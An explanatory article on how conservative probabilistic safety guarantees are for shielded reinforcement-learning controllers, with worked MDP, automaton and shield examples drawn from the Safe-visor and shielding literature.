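# How conservative are probabilistic safety guarantees for learned controllers under logical specifications?

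## What a probabilistic safety guarantee says, and what makes it conservative

A probabilistic safety guarantee is a proven upper limit on the probability that a controlled machine breaks a given rule, from a given starting state and over a given number of steps. Engineers look for such guarantees when a robot, vehicle or motor runs under a learned controller, which is one produced by training and not formally verified. Typically it is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward signal. Engineers place a shield between the controller and the machine. The shield is a run-time component that allows, blocks or replaces the actions the controller proposes, and the guarantee covers the controller and shield together. Such guarantees tend to be conservative, in that the proven limit is usually much higher than the rate of violations in operation,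 and the shield may block actions that would have done no harm.

The guarantee is probabilistic because the world is noisy. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* that without randomness, every state is either absolutely safe or absolutely unsafe. When outcomes are random, every action available in a state can carry a large risk, and there may be no policy that never breaks the rule. For an autonomous taxi, they suggest a rule that limits the probability of a collision with other cars to 0.5%.

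### Supervising a controller instead of verifying it

Verifying the learned controller itself would be simpler, at least in principle. Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2021), in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a reason for not relying on this. They consider controllers whose action in a given state is unknown until the system reaches that state, and which may act differently in the same state at another time. They remark that engineers who could predict the controller might be able to verify it and do without supervision. This reasoning rests on what the engineer knows, not on a theorem about neural networks, and it applies equally to a black box bought from a third party.

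Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) also argue, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, that the safety rule and the part of the environment that matters for it may be small enough to analyse even when the learning algorithm is complex. A shield built from that analysis works with almost any learner, during training as well as after it. However, the engineer computes the guarantee without knowing what the controller will do, which causes much of the conservatism.

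For example, a learned controller might drive a delivery cart on a raised loading dock. At each control step, the sensors report the cart's state and the controller proposes an action. The shield then calculates an upper limit on the probability that the cart falls off the dock, assuming it executes this action and a verified fallback controller, the safety advisor, drives from then on. The designer sets the tolerated violation probability η, the maximum acceptable probability of breaking the rule. If the limit is no higher than η, the shield sends the proposed action to the motors. Otherwise it sends the safety advisor's action. The cart moves, partly by chance, and the cycle repeats.

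Designs differ a good deal in the test they use, and also in where the shield sits. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a second arrangement, in which the shield comes before the learner and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. The safety advisor is no substitute for the learned controller, because it aims only to keep the probability of violation as low as possible. A cart may achieve that by moving slowly around the middle of the dock without delivering anything.

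### The model, and the lowest risk that any policy can reach

The calculations need a model, and the standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, one of them the starting state, a set of actions, and for each action in each state a probability distribution over next states. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the general form used by Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, it may look at the whole history of the run and may choose at random. Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, and every event has a definite probability. The violation probability over a horizon of H steps is the probability that the run enters a bad state at some point within those H steps. (Heck and colleagues set no deadline and count a violation whenever it comes.)

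The cart example has three states: clear, edge and fallen. From the clear state, driving slowly takes the cart to the edge with probability 0.05, and driving fast does so with probability 0.2; otherwise the cart stays clear. From the clear state, the cart can also take a shortcut along the rim, which makes the cart fall immediately with probability 0.04 and otherwise leaves it clear. At the edge, the cart falls with probability 0.02 if it drives slowly and 0.05 if it drives fast; otherwise it returns to the clear state. A fallen cart stays fallen. The cart starts in the clear state, and H is 2.

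The optimal violation probability, V_min, is the lowest violation probability that any policy can reach. On a finite model one computes it backwards from the end, by a recursion that Zhong and colleagues use to build their safety advisor. Write Vₙ(s) for the lowest probability of a violation when the system is in state s with n steps left. Then:

V₀(s) = 1 if s is a bad state, and 0 otherwise;

Vₙ₊₁(s) = 1 if s is a bad state, and otherwise the minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′.

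With one step left, the safest action at the edge is to drive slowly, so V₁(edge) = 0.02. In the clear, V₁ is 0 because slow driving cannot tip the cart off in a single step. With two steps left in the clear, slow driving gives 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, fast driving gives 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, and the shortcut gives 0.04 × 1 = 0.04. The cart's V_min is the smallest of these, 0.001. The recursion also yields the safety advisor, which takes the minimising action for each state and number of steps left. In this example, that action is always to drive slowly.

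A third step would nearly double the minimum violation probability, to 0.00195. A violation probability therefore means little without its horizon, and over a long enough run even the best policy's may exceed η. Zhong and colleagues therefore set the safety advisor's horizon to the longest one for which the minimum stays within η from every safe state of the finite model.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

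Suppose the cart's designer sets η at 0.1. This is a decision about what is acceptable and doesn't describe how the cart behaves.

Suppose also that the shield lets the learned controller drive fast all the time and that, unusually, the engineer knows it will. The cart reaches the edge with probability 0.2 and then falls with probability 0.05, so the true violation probability is 0.01. The engineer has to prove an upper limit on this probability using a simplified model of the cart. At each step, the model may diverge from the real cart with probability up to 0.035. The proof has to treat every divergence as a possible fall, so it adds 0.035 to 0.01 twice. The result, 0.08, is the certified bound, which is the upper limit that the method proves.

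In order of size:

V_min (0.001) ≤ true violation probability (0.01) ≤ certified bound (0.08) ≤ η (0.1)

The first inequality holds because no policy can do better than the minimum. The second holds if the proof is correct and its assumptions about the real cart are true. The third is the condition for the design to pass. Reading η as a forecast means expecting the cart to fall once in ten runs, which overstates the true probability by a factor of ten. Quoting V_min as the failure probability of the deployed cart understates it by the same factor. Only part of the gap between 0.001 and 0.08 is slack in the proof, since the 0.009 between V_min and the true probability is the added risk of driving fast, which the designer may well be glad to accept.

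The true violation probability of a real machine is seldom known, so engineers estimate it by simulation. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated a DC motor 100,000 times, with a supervisor overseeing its learned controller and η, the allowed violation probability, set to 0.001. No run broke the rule. With 95% confidence, the true violation probability in the simulated model is therefore below about 0.00003, at least thirty times lower than the guarantee required.

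### A loose number and needless interference

People call a guarantee conservative in two senses. The first is that the certified bound exceeds the true violation probability of the same controlled system. This difference is the bound gap, and for the cart it is 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07. A large gap can come from not knowing the controller rather than from a defect in the proof. The bound then has to cover every controller that could be used with the shield, so a cautious controller's violation probability will be far below a bound that an aggressive one might nearly reach.

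In the second sense, a shield is conservative when it overrides actions that the tolerated risk would have allowed, and permissive to the extent that it leaves the controller's safe behaviour unchanged. Researchers often measure permissiveness as the share of proposed actions that the shield allows. This is convenient but a little crude, since it also counts necessary blocks against the shield. The DC motor's supervisor accepted 84.73% of the learned controller's inputs. Not all of the remaining 15% can be attributed to conservatism, because every simulated run without the supervisor broke the rule.

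A loose bound causes needless interference when the shield uses it to test actions. Suppose the learned controller proposes the shortcut on the first step. If the cart takes it and the safety advisor drives afterwards, the true violation probability is 0.04, well below the threshold η = 0.1. But the shield uses the simplified model, so it has to add the same 0.07 as before, gets 0.11, and blocks the shortcut. The designer could raise η to 0.12 to allow the shortcut, but that would mean accepting a risk that the shortcut does not carry, and the shield would no longer protect against another action that did carry it.

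Interference can also arise without a bound gap. Heck and colleagues tested shields on a small grid, a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, using a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices. Without a shield, the agent fell into the pit with probability 0.125, below the threshold of 0.2, so it needed no correction. A classical shield, which permits only actions that leave the minimal risk unchanged, allowed 2% of the agent's actions. The violation probability dropped to exactly zero, matching the shield's guarantee. The interference arose because the shield enforced a much stricter rule than the threshold required. How much a shield interferes depends heavily on the environment. In the larger of two drone-delivery models, the same kind of shield allowed 98.7% of a timid agent's actions.

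### From Simplex to Safe-visor

Both the arrangement and the complaint about it are older than deep learning. Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 article. As a 2008 dissertation by Crenshaw summarizes it, Simplex switches between a high-assurance and a high-performance control subsystem. Simplex designs typically hand over control at the border of an elliptical region of states from which the verified controller can still recover. Zhong and colleagues judge this region to be usually very conservative, so that it restricts the high-performance controller unnecessarily. Bloem and colleagues proposed the shield in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to their inputs, and Alshiekh and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning in a 2018 conference paper. Those shields forbade violations outright. Jansen and colleagues, in a paper first circulated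 in 2018, allowed small probabilities of violation. Their shield compares an action's risk with that of the safest available action and blocks the action if the ratio is too high, but Heck and colleagues show that this local test does not keep the total risk below any chosen limit. In 2019, Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo presented the Safe-visor architecture for noisy systems with continuous states, such as motors and vehicles. Its supervisor accepts or rejects each proposed input, and its safety advisor supplies the fallback. The 2021 version accounts for the error from dividing the continuous states into cells. The 2019 guarantee had left this error out, so only experiments could support it.

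### Where the slack enters

Some of the conservatism comes from how the rule is written, before any calculation starts. The DC motor may use a wide band of speeds until it enters a certain narrow range, and must stay within a tighter band afterwards. A rule that only names a set of safe states cannot express this change, so a designer limited to such rules must impose the tighter band from the start. Automata, which are finite machines that record progress on a rule, avoid this problem by recording whether the motor has entered the narrow range.

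Another source of conservatism is that a shield observes only one run, while a violation probability covers all possible runs, so the shield's design must rely on assumptions about the runs it doesn't observe. Heck and colleagues prove that for tolerated probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can keep every controller within the limit without interfering with some safe controllers.

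The cart's allowance of 0.035 per step comes from the finite abstraction, the finite model that stands in for a continuous system, and it accumulates with the horizon. Other methods avoid the finite model and look for a certificate, a function of the state that does not rise on average. A general inequality then gives a bound, but it has to hold for every process that meets this condition, so it may be far from tight for any particular one. If the engineer has estimated the transition probabilities from samples, the bound must also hold for all the models that the samples leave plausible, and with few samples these include some very dangerous ones.

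## Rules written as automata instead of safe sets

The simplest safety rule, which control engineers call an invariance property, requires the system to stay inside a given set of states at every step. Simplex designs enforce rules of this kind, and the 2019 version of Safe-visor could handle only these. The DC motor's rule does not fit this form because it depends on what has already happened in the run.

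Zhong and colleagues require the motor's current to stay within fixed limits and its speed to stay within a wide band, from 1.5π to 2.5π radians per second. If the speed ever enters a narrow band, from 1.875π to 2.125π, it must keep to a middle band, from 1.75π to 2.25π, for the rest of the run. (The text of the paper gives 2.215π as the top of the narrow band. The formal definition of the labels has 2.125π, which is probably the intended value, since all three bands are then centred on 2π.)

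A speed of 1.6π is therefore allowed until the motor enters the narrow band, and violates the rule after that. The safe set "stay in the wide band" would still allow 1.6π afterwards, and "stay in the middle band" would forbid it from the start.

### The automaton and its labels

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states Q, a starting state q₀, a finite alphabet Π, a transition function τ that gives the next state for each state and letter, and a set F of accepting states. It reads a finite word one letter at a time and accepts the word if it ends in a state in F.

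The letters come from a labelling function L, which assigns one letter to every possible output of the system. The outputs are the quantities that the rule mentions, here the motor's speed and current. A run with outputs y(0), y(1), y(2) becomes the word L(y(0)), L(y(1)), L(y(2)), called its trace.

The five labels in the paper overlap as printed, so that a speed of 2π carries both the label for the narrow band and the label for the middle band. A function can give each output only one label. Four labels with the same borders and no overlap are enough:

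| Label | Speed, with the current within its limits | Next state from "free" | Next state from "committed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| narrow | 1.875π to 2.125π | committed | committed |
| middle | the rest of 1.75π to 2.25π | free | committed |
| wide | the rest of 1.5π to 2.5π | free | violated |
| outside | any other speed, or any speed with the current out of limits | violated | violated |

The automaton starts in "free" and stays there while the motor uses the wide band. When the speed first enters the narrow band, the automaton moves to "committed" and can't return to "free". If the speed then leaves the middle band, the automaton moves to "violated", which is the only accepting state and has no exit. The speeds 1.6π, 1.9π, 1.6π therefore break the rule at the third reading, but the same speeds in the order 1.6π, 1.6π, 1.9π don't break it.

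In this automaton, a run that ends in the accepting state has broken the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which the accepting states are the safe ones. Anyone who combines an automaton from one paper with a formula from another has to check that their conventions match, since a mismatch turns the violation probability into its complement.

### Temporal logic, and the prefixes that settle a rule

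Engineers can also write the rule as a formula and have software translate it into an automaton. The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". G p means that p holds at every step from now on, F p that it holds at some step, and X p that it holds at the next one. The formula p U q means that q holds at some step and p holds at every step before that. The motor's rule is

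G(not outside) and G(narrow → G(narrow or middle)).

Standard LTL describes infinite traces. For a fixed horizon, engineers use LTL over finite traces (LTLf), which describes traces of any finite length. *DeepDFA* (2026) recommends LTLf for goals and safety constraints in finite-horizon planning. Every LTLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

A finite run can violate a formula merely because the run ends. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a hot-water tank whose inlet valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds, with one step per second. Their formula, written for infinite runs, requires that if the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it is also open at the two steps after that. LTLf has two versions of "next", which *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists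 as strong and weak. Strong next requires that another step exists, while weak next is also true at the last step. With strong next throughout, a run violates the formula if the valve opens in either of the last two steps, because the formula then requires steps that don't exist. Such runs add to the violation probability even though the valve was not misused. Writing the requirement with weak next removes this addition.

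A guarantee needs finite evidence from the formula. A bad prefix is a finite beginning of a run after which no continuation can satisfy the rule, and a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a bad prefix. The motor's rule is a safety property. A good prefix is a finite beginning after which no continuation can break the rule, and a rule is co-safe if every run that fulfils it has a good prefix. Zhong and colleagues give the example of two cars whose distance must reach the range from 0 to 3 within eight steps and stay there for three, without leaving the range from 0 to 10.

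For a safety property, the designer builds an automaton that accepts the bad prefixes and requires the probability of acceptance to be at most η. For a co-safety property, the automaton accepts the good prefixes, and this probability must be at least 1 − η. A run that reaches the horizon undecided counts as safe with a bad-prefix automaton but as a failure with a good-prefix automaton.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) works with regular safety properties, those whose bad prefixes some DFA can recognise, and notes that these go beyond the safety properties of LTL. A standard example is the rule that a heartbeat signal must appear at every second step, whatever happens at the steps between. An automaton can express this rule with three states, two to track odd and even steps and one for violation, but no LTL formula over that signal alone can express it.

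Other rules depend on the whole infinite run. For example, no finite run fulfils "return to the charging station again and again", and none breaks it as long as the robot can still get back. *Follow the STARs* (2025) develops shields for learned policies under this wider class of rules, called ω-regular. A bound over a finite horizon cannot cover such a rule directly, so the designer has to replace it with something like "return at least once every hour".

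### The product model

Once a rule depends on history, the physical state alone no longer determines which actions are safe. Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield for a water tank that holds 100 litres and takes in up to 2 litres per second while its valve is open. The shield does not let the valve open above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres while nothing flowed out. But at 95 litres, a valve that has already been open for three seconds is safe because it can close at once. The shield must therefore track how long the valve has been open as well as the water level.

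The product model supplies this by pairing each state s of the system with a state q of the automaton. The first pair is (s₀, τ(q₀, L(s₀))), where L(s) is the label of the output in state s, so the automaton reads the first label before the system moves. When the controller takes action a, the system moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the automaton reads the label of s′ and moves to q′ = τ(q, L(s′)). Because q′ is fixed once s′ is known, the pair (s′, q′) also has probability P(s′ | s, a), and pairs of s′ with any other automaton state have probability zero.

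In this larger model, the history-dependent rule is a safe set again: avoid every pair whose automaton state is in F. The lowest violation probability then follows from the same backward recursion as before, now over pairs. For a bad-prefix automaton, with n steps left,

V₀(s, q) = 1 if q is in F, and 0 otherwise;

Vₙ₊₁(s, q) = 1 if q is in F, and otherwise the minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ(s′, τ(q, L(s′))), where the sum runs over all next states s′.

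V_min is the value of the first pair with H steps left. For a good-prefix automaton, the recursion takes the maximum over actions, and V_min is one minus the result. Zhong and colleagues add terms for the error of the finite abstraction, and their recursions reduce to these when that error is zero.

Suppose the delivery cart on the loading dock must not fall and may visit the edge at most once. The automaton has a state for "visit unused", one for "visit used" and one for "violated". With one step left and the visit unused, a cart in the clear state should drive slowly, which carries no risk. If it has used its visit, driving slowly breaks the rule with probability 0.05, driving fast with 0.2 and taking the shortcut with 0.04. The shortcut is then the safest action, although the cart's position and the time left are the same. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore define their policies on pairs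 of physical and automaton states. They point out that for rules more complex than a safe set, a policy that depends only on the physical state may miss the required safety probability or earn less reward than it could.

The cart now runs for three steps. With two steps left, the minimum is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.04 = 0.0592 from the edge with the visit used, and 0.001 from the clear state with the visit unused. The best first action is to drive slowly, which gives V_min = 0.05 × 0.0592 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.004.

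A designer limited to safe sets would have to forbid the edge altogether. The shortcut then has the smallest risk per step, 0.04, so the best policy always takes it, and V_min rises to 1 − 0.96³, about 0.115. If η is 0.1, no controller can meet the stricter rule.

The stricter rule also produces a worse safety advisor. An advisor that minimises the risk of touching the edge keeps taking the shortcut, so it falls off with probability 0.115. The advisor for the true rule drives slowly and may touch the edge, but it breaks the true rule about thirty times less often. A rule that is too strict still gives a valid upper limit, but the fallback controller built for it may act mainly to avoid something harmless.

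The product also works with adversarial disturbances or uncertain transition probabilities. *Towards Safe AI* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a quadrotor that follows a ground vehicle. The paper models disturbances as an opponent's moves, so each step of the recursion takes the minimum over control inputs of the maximum over disturbances. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces the maximum over disturbances with a maximum over a set of possible transition probabilities.

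The shield can replace the exact minimum with any function β that assigns each pair a number between 0 and 1 and that one step of the recursion does not increase at any pair. Any such β is an upper bound on the lowest violation probability in the worst case. If β is too high, the guarantee still holds, but the shield has less risk to distribute among the controller's actions.

### The same run under two rules

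The effect of an overly strict rule is easiest to see when the controller is fixed. In an invented example, a motor runs for ten steps. At each step, independently of the others, its speed is outside the wide band with probability 0.01 and outside the middle band with probability 0.05, which includes the 0.01. The requirement switches from the wide band to the middle band after step five.

Under the automaton, a run succeeds if the speed is in the wide band for the first five steps and in the middle band for the last five. The probability of success is 0.99⁵ × 0.95⁵, or about 0.74, so the probability of a violation is about 0.26. Under the safe set "always keep to the middle band", the probability of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and the probability of a violation is about 0.40.

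The motor behaves identically in both calculations, so the difference of 0.14 comes entirely from the specification. It is the probability that a run leaves the middle band at least once in the first five steps, while this is still allowed, and never violates the specification. The figure of 0.40 is calculated correctly and without approximation, but with η at 0.3 the design fails even though its true violation probability is below the threshold. Better noise models or finer grids would not change this.

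How much the automaton recovers depends on when the switch happens. If it happens after k steps, the success probability is 0.99ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ, which rises from 0.60 when the strict stage applies from the start to 0.90 when it never applies. An automaton helps most when the run spends a long time under the looser requirement and the controller uses that freedom.

By this measure, the automaton could gain nothing in the DC motor experiment. Zhong and colleagues start the simulated motor at a speed of 2π, in the middle of the narrow band. Since the automaton reads the first output before the first move, it is in "committed" from the start, and the rule is equivalent to "stay in the middle band" for the whole seven minutes. The supervisor's acceptance rate of 84.73% is therefore a result for a safe set. To measure what the automaton recovers, one could start the motor at 1.8π, which is in the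 middle band but outside the narrow one, ask the learned controller to track a speed in the wide band for a while, and compare the acceptance rates under the two rules.

### What the automaton costs, and where it cannot help

The first drawback of using an automaton is that it enlarges the problem. The motor's finite abstraction has 1,601 states, and pairing them with the states of a three-state automaton gives 4,803 pairs. Pairs whose automaton state is "violated" always have the value 1 and need no calculation, so the work roughly doubles. The table of transition probabilities does not grow, because the motor's physics is the same in every automaton state.

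Rules that count steps need larger automata. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, give the example of a region that the system may not revisit until it has been to a second region or ten steps have passed. An automaton for this rule needs a separate state for each number of steps remaining, or about a dozen states in all. Two such rules with separate counters can need more than a hundred. Goodall and Belardinelli note that the time for checking a policy is polynomial in the number of pairs of system and automaton states, so the difficulty is the number of pairs. If the model already nearly fills the computer's memory, a designer may reasonably prefer a somewhat stricter rule with a smaller automaton.

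The automaton also needs correct labels to track the requirement. In the 2023 paper, Zhong and colleagues assume that the system's full state is available, and the 2021 paper leaves partly observed systems to future work. Suppose the motor's speed is 1.88π and the sensor reports 1.87π. The requirement has switched to the middle band, but the supervisor's automaton is still in "free". A shield for a safe set recovers from such an error at the next correct reading. The automaton stays wrong until the speed enters the narrow band again, and until then the supervisor may let the motor slow down to 1.6π.

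The designer can guard against this by treating every reading near the border as a visit to the narrow band. The guarantee then still holds if the sensor's error has a known limit, but in some runs the strict stage begins too early and part of the gain is lost. A finite abstraction creates the same uncertainty near each border, because it gives the speed only to within a stated error.

Writing a rule as an automaton does not help if noise is certain to break the rule eventually. Reed and Lahijanian point out that under unbounded noise, the probability of staying in a bounded set forever is zero, so they assume bounded noise. If the system has at least a fixed probability p > 0 of leaving the set at each step, whatever the safe state and action, then the probability of staying in the set for n steps is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows.

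The motor has unbounded Gaussian noise, and even its wide band is bounded, so without a deadline its V_min would be 1 under both the automaton and the safe set. Its seven minutes contain 21,000 steps of 0.02 seconds, so an η of 0.001 allows an average violation probability of about 5 in 100 million per step. Co-safe rules can avoid this problem, because once a run has produced a good prefix, the rule stays fulfilled whatever the later noise.

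## What a shield that sees only one run can promise

Suppose an engineer has written the rule exactly as intended and knows every transition probability in a finite MDP or finite product model. Then neither the rule nor the model adds slack, and all the remaining slack comes from supervising a controller one run at a time.

Heck and colleagues treat a shield as a function that takes the history of the run and the controller's proposed choice, and returns the choice that the machine executes. A choice is a probability distribution over actions, or a single action if the controller does not randomise. The shield cannot look up what the controller would do in another state. Ideally, it would have strong safety, meaning that every controller has a violation probability of at most η once the shield is attached. It would also have strong permissiveness, meaning that every controller whose violation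 probability is already at most η runs unchanged.

### When no violation is tolerated

If η is 0, a shield can have both properties. Alshiekh and colleagues build one by solving a game. In each round, the environment makes any move the model permits, and the system responds with an action. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every possible outcome lies in this region, so the run never leaves it.

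The shield also blocks no more actions than necessary, because after any blocked action the environment can force a violation. If every development in the model has a positive probability, the violation does too, whatever the controller does later, so a controller with a violation probability of zero would never have proposed the action.

In their water tank, for example, the shield does not let the valve close when about three litres are left, because the tank could run dry before the valve is allowed to open again. Closing the valve would do no harm if nobody drew water, but the shield does not account for how likely that is.

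For an MDP, the classical shield uses V_min(s), the value of V_min when the run starts in state s. It allows an action a in s only if Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_min(s′) = V_min(s). If some policy can avoid violations altogether, the shield therefore keeps every controller's violation probability at zero, as it did for the timid agent in the corridor.

An engineer can check a limit of zero one branch at a time, because the total is zero exactly when every branch contributes zero. With a positive limit, whether one branch's contribution is acceptable depends on what the others contribute.

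### Comparing each action with the safest one

The ratio test of Jansen and colleagues uses val(a), the lowest violation probability that any policy can reach after taking action a. Let opt be the smallest of these values in the current state. The δ-shield allows a if

δ · val(a) ≤ opt,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0, all of them do. The shield is a lookup table, so engineers can change δ while the machine runs. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever the controller stops making progress.

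An example by Heck and colleagues shows the weakness of this test. It has three states in a row. In each of the first two, the controller chooses between a cautious action, which moves to the next state without risk, and a risky one, which causes a violation with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves to the same next state. The third state has only one action, which causes a violation with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends the run safely. No policy can avoid this last risk, so V_min is 0.1. A controller that takes one of the two earlier risks has a violation probability of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and one that takes both has the worst-case probability of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

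Let η be 0.2, so that the controller may take either risk but not both. In the first state, the risky action has val = 0.19, since the calculation assumes cautious behaviour afterwards, and opt is 0.1. In the second state, both numbers are the same again. If δ is at most 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, the shield allows both risky actions and the violation probability can reach 0.271. If δ is higher, the shield blocks both, and half of η goes unused. No value of δ fits, because the right decision in the second state depends on what the controller did in the first. (The paper's introduction sets the limit at 0.1, which would rule out even a single risky action. Its later calculations use 0.2.)

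At every step, the test assumes the safest possible behaviour from the next step on. If the row had twenty such choices before the last step instead of two, val and opt would still be 0.19 and 0.1 in every one of those states, but a controller that took every risk would break the rule with probability 1 − 0.9²¹, or about 0.89. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may break the rule with high probability. They mention a stricter test that assumes the worst later decisions instead of the best, but warn that it may leave some states with no permitted action.

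The ratio also gives odd results at the extremes. If the safest action carries no risk, opt is 0, and any δ above zero makes the shield block every action that carries any risk. If opt already equals η = 0.2 and δ is 0.5, the shield allows an action with val = 0.28, and after that single step the limit can no longer be met.

Replacing the ratio with a fixed limit does not solve the problem. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a shield that allows an action if the lowest attainable violation probability over the next h steps stays within a set limit. With a limit of 0.2, both risky actions in the example pass at 0.19 each, and the total violation probability is again 0.271. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that their shield ignores the risk accumulated before the current state, which keeps the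 computation tractable. The run may therefore reach a state where no action meets the limit. In that case, the shield allows the actions whose safety is within a chosen margin of the safest action's.

Shields of this kind can still help a great deal. Jansen and colleagues trained a learner on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In a small maze with one ghost, the learner won 84% of its training games with the δ-shield and 4% without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it won no games with or without the shield, although its scores were higher with it. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, which was not far enough to stop the ghosts from encircling the player.

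### A five-state model that defeats every shield

Even a shield with a full memory of the run cannot have both strong properties in every model if η is positive. Heck and colleagues prove this with a very small model. The run moves from the start to a left or a right state, each with probability 0.5. In either state, the controller can take a careful action, which leads to a safe final state, or a reckless one, which always leads to a violation state. If η is 0.5, a controller that is reckless in only one of these states is safe because its violation probability is 0.5, but being reckless in both raises that probability to 1.

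Suppose we attach a shield with both strong safety and strong permissiveness to the controller that is reckless on both sides. On a run that goes left, the shield either changes the reckless choice or leaves it alone.

If the shield changes the choice, strong permissiveness fails. A controller that is reckless on the left and careful on the right is safe, but on a run that goes left, the shield receives the same inputs as before, so it changes this controller's choice too.

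If the shield leaves the choice alone, it must change the reckless choice on the right, since the violation probability would otherwise exceed 0.5. A controller that is careful on the left and reckless on the right is also safe, but on the right the shield receives the same inputs as before and so changes the controller's choice. Strong permissiveness fails again, so no such shield exists.

The argument extends to every η strictly between 0 and 1. Let x be the smaller of η/2 and (1 − η)/2. The start now leads to the left state and the right state with probability x each, directly to a violation with probability η − x, and otherwise to the safe end. Being reckless on one side gives a violation probability of exactly η, and being reckless on both gives η + x. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

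The proof allows the shield unlimited memory and computing time and assumes a fully known model, so a faster solver would not help. Placing the shield before the controller makes no difference either, because the shield's list of permitted choices depends on the same history. The obstacle is missing information, because the violation probability is a sum over the whole tree of possible runs and the shield has no information about what the controller would do on other branches.

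### Incurred risk and incurred safety

A shield therefore has to assume something about the branches that did not occur. Heck and colleagues design one shield around the best case and another around the worst. Each keeps a running total over the history. (The supervisor in Safe-visor also bases its decisions on the history.)

Write V_max(s) for the highest violation probability that any policy can reach from state s. Let Q_min(s, d) be the violation probability if the controller makes choice d in s and behaves as safely as possible afterwards, and Q_max(s, d) the same with the most dangerous behaviour afterwards. Suppose the run has passed through the states s₀ to s_t, the machine has executed the choices d₁ to d_t, and the controller now proposes d_{t+1}. Then

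incurred risk = Σ Pr(hₖ) · (Q_min(sₖ, d_{k+1}) − V_min(sₖ)),

incurred safety = Σ Pr(hₖ) · (V_max(sₖ) − Q_max(sₖ, d_{k+1})),

where both sums run from k = 0 to t. Pr(hₖ) is the probability that a run follows the observed path up to step k, given the choices made on it. Each term of the first sum is the extra risk of one choice compared with the safest, weighted by the probability of getting that far. The second sum measures in the same way how much safer the choices were than the most dangerous ones.

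The optimistic shield allows the proposal if the incurred risk is at most η − V_min(s₀). The pessimistic shield allows it if the incurred safety is at least V_max(s₀) − η. Otherwise, each restricts the controller to the safest actions.

In the three-state example with η = 0.2, suppose the controller tosses a fair coin in the first state to choose between the risky and the cautious action. Q_min is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145, so the incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045. This is within the budget of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the optimistic shield allows the coin toss. Q_max is 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305, so the incurred safety is 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405. The pessimistic shield blocks the coin toss because it requires at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071.

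Suppose the same controller always takes the risky action in the second state. If the coin flip led to the cautious action, this part of the run has a weight of 0.5, and the second choice adds 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, for a total of 0.09. If it led to the risky action and no violation occurred, the weight is 0.45 and the total is 0.0855. Both totals are below 0.1, so the optimistic shield never intervenes, even though the controller's true violation probability of 0.2305 is above η. The shield observes only one branch in each run, and either branch would be acceptable if the controller were cautious on the other.

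The pessimistic shield replaces the coin toss with the cautious action, which has an incurred safety of 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081. This is more than the required 0.071, so the shield then allows the risky action in the second state, and the violation probability is 0.19. But it blocks a controller that takes only the first risk, even though that controller's violation probability is also 0.19.

The optimistic shield is strongly permissive. The risk incurred on a single run is at most the controller's violation probability minus V_min, so a safe controller cannot exhaust the budget. The shield's safety guarantee is weak because it ensures only that the choices executed on the observed run match those of some safe policy, which may differ from the actual controller elsewhere.

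The pessimistic shield reverses these strengths. The incurred safety on a single run never exceeds V_max minus the controller's violation probability. Once the incurred safety reaches V_max − η, the violation probability must therefore be at most η, whatever the controller does on other branches. This gives strong safety, but the permissiveness is weak because the shield may intervene whenever the observed choices match those of some unsafe policy.

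The weights Pr(hₖ) make both shields insensitive to individual choices on long, noisy runs. After ten steps with two equally likely outcomes each, the weight is below 0.001. A choice that makes a violation certain then adds less than 0.001 to the incurred risk, so the optimistic shield will probably allow it. A perfectly safe choice adds equally little to the incurred safety, which may never grow enough for the pessimistic shield to loosen its restrictions.

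### Deciding which safe controllers to admit

In the five-state model with η = 0.5, the pessimistic shield blocks the reckless action on both sides, so the violation probability is 0 and none of η is used. The shield could safely allow that action on one side. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe.

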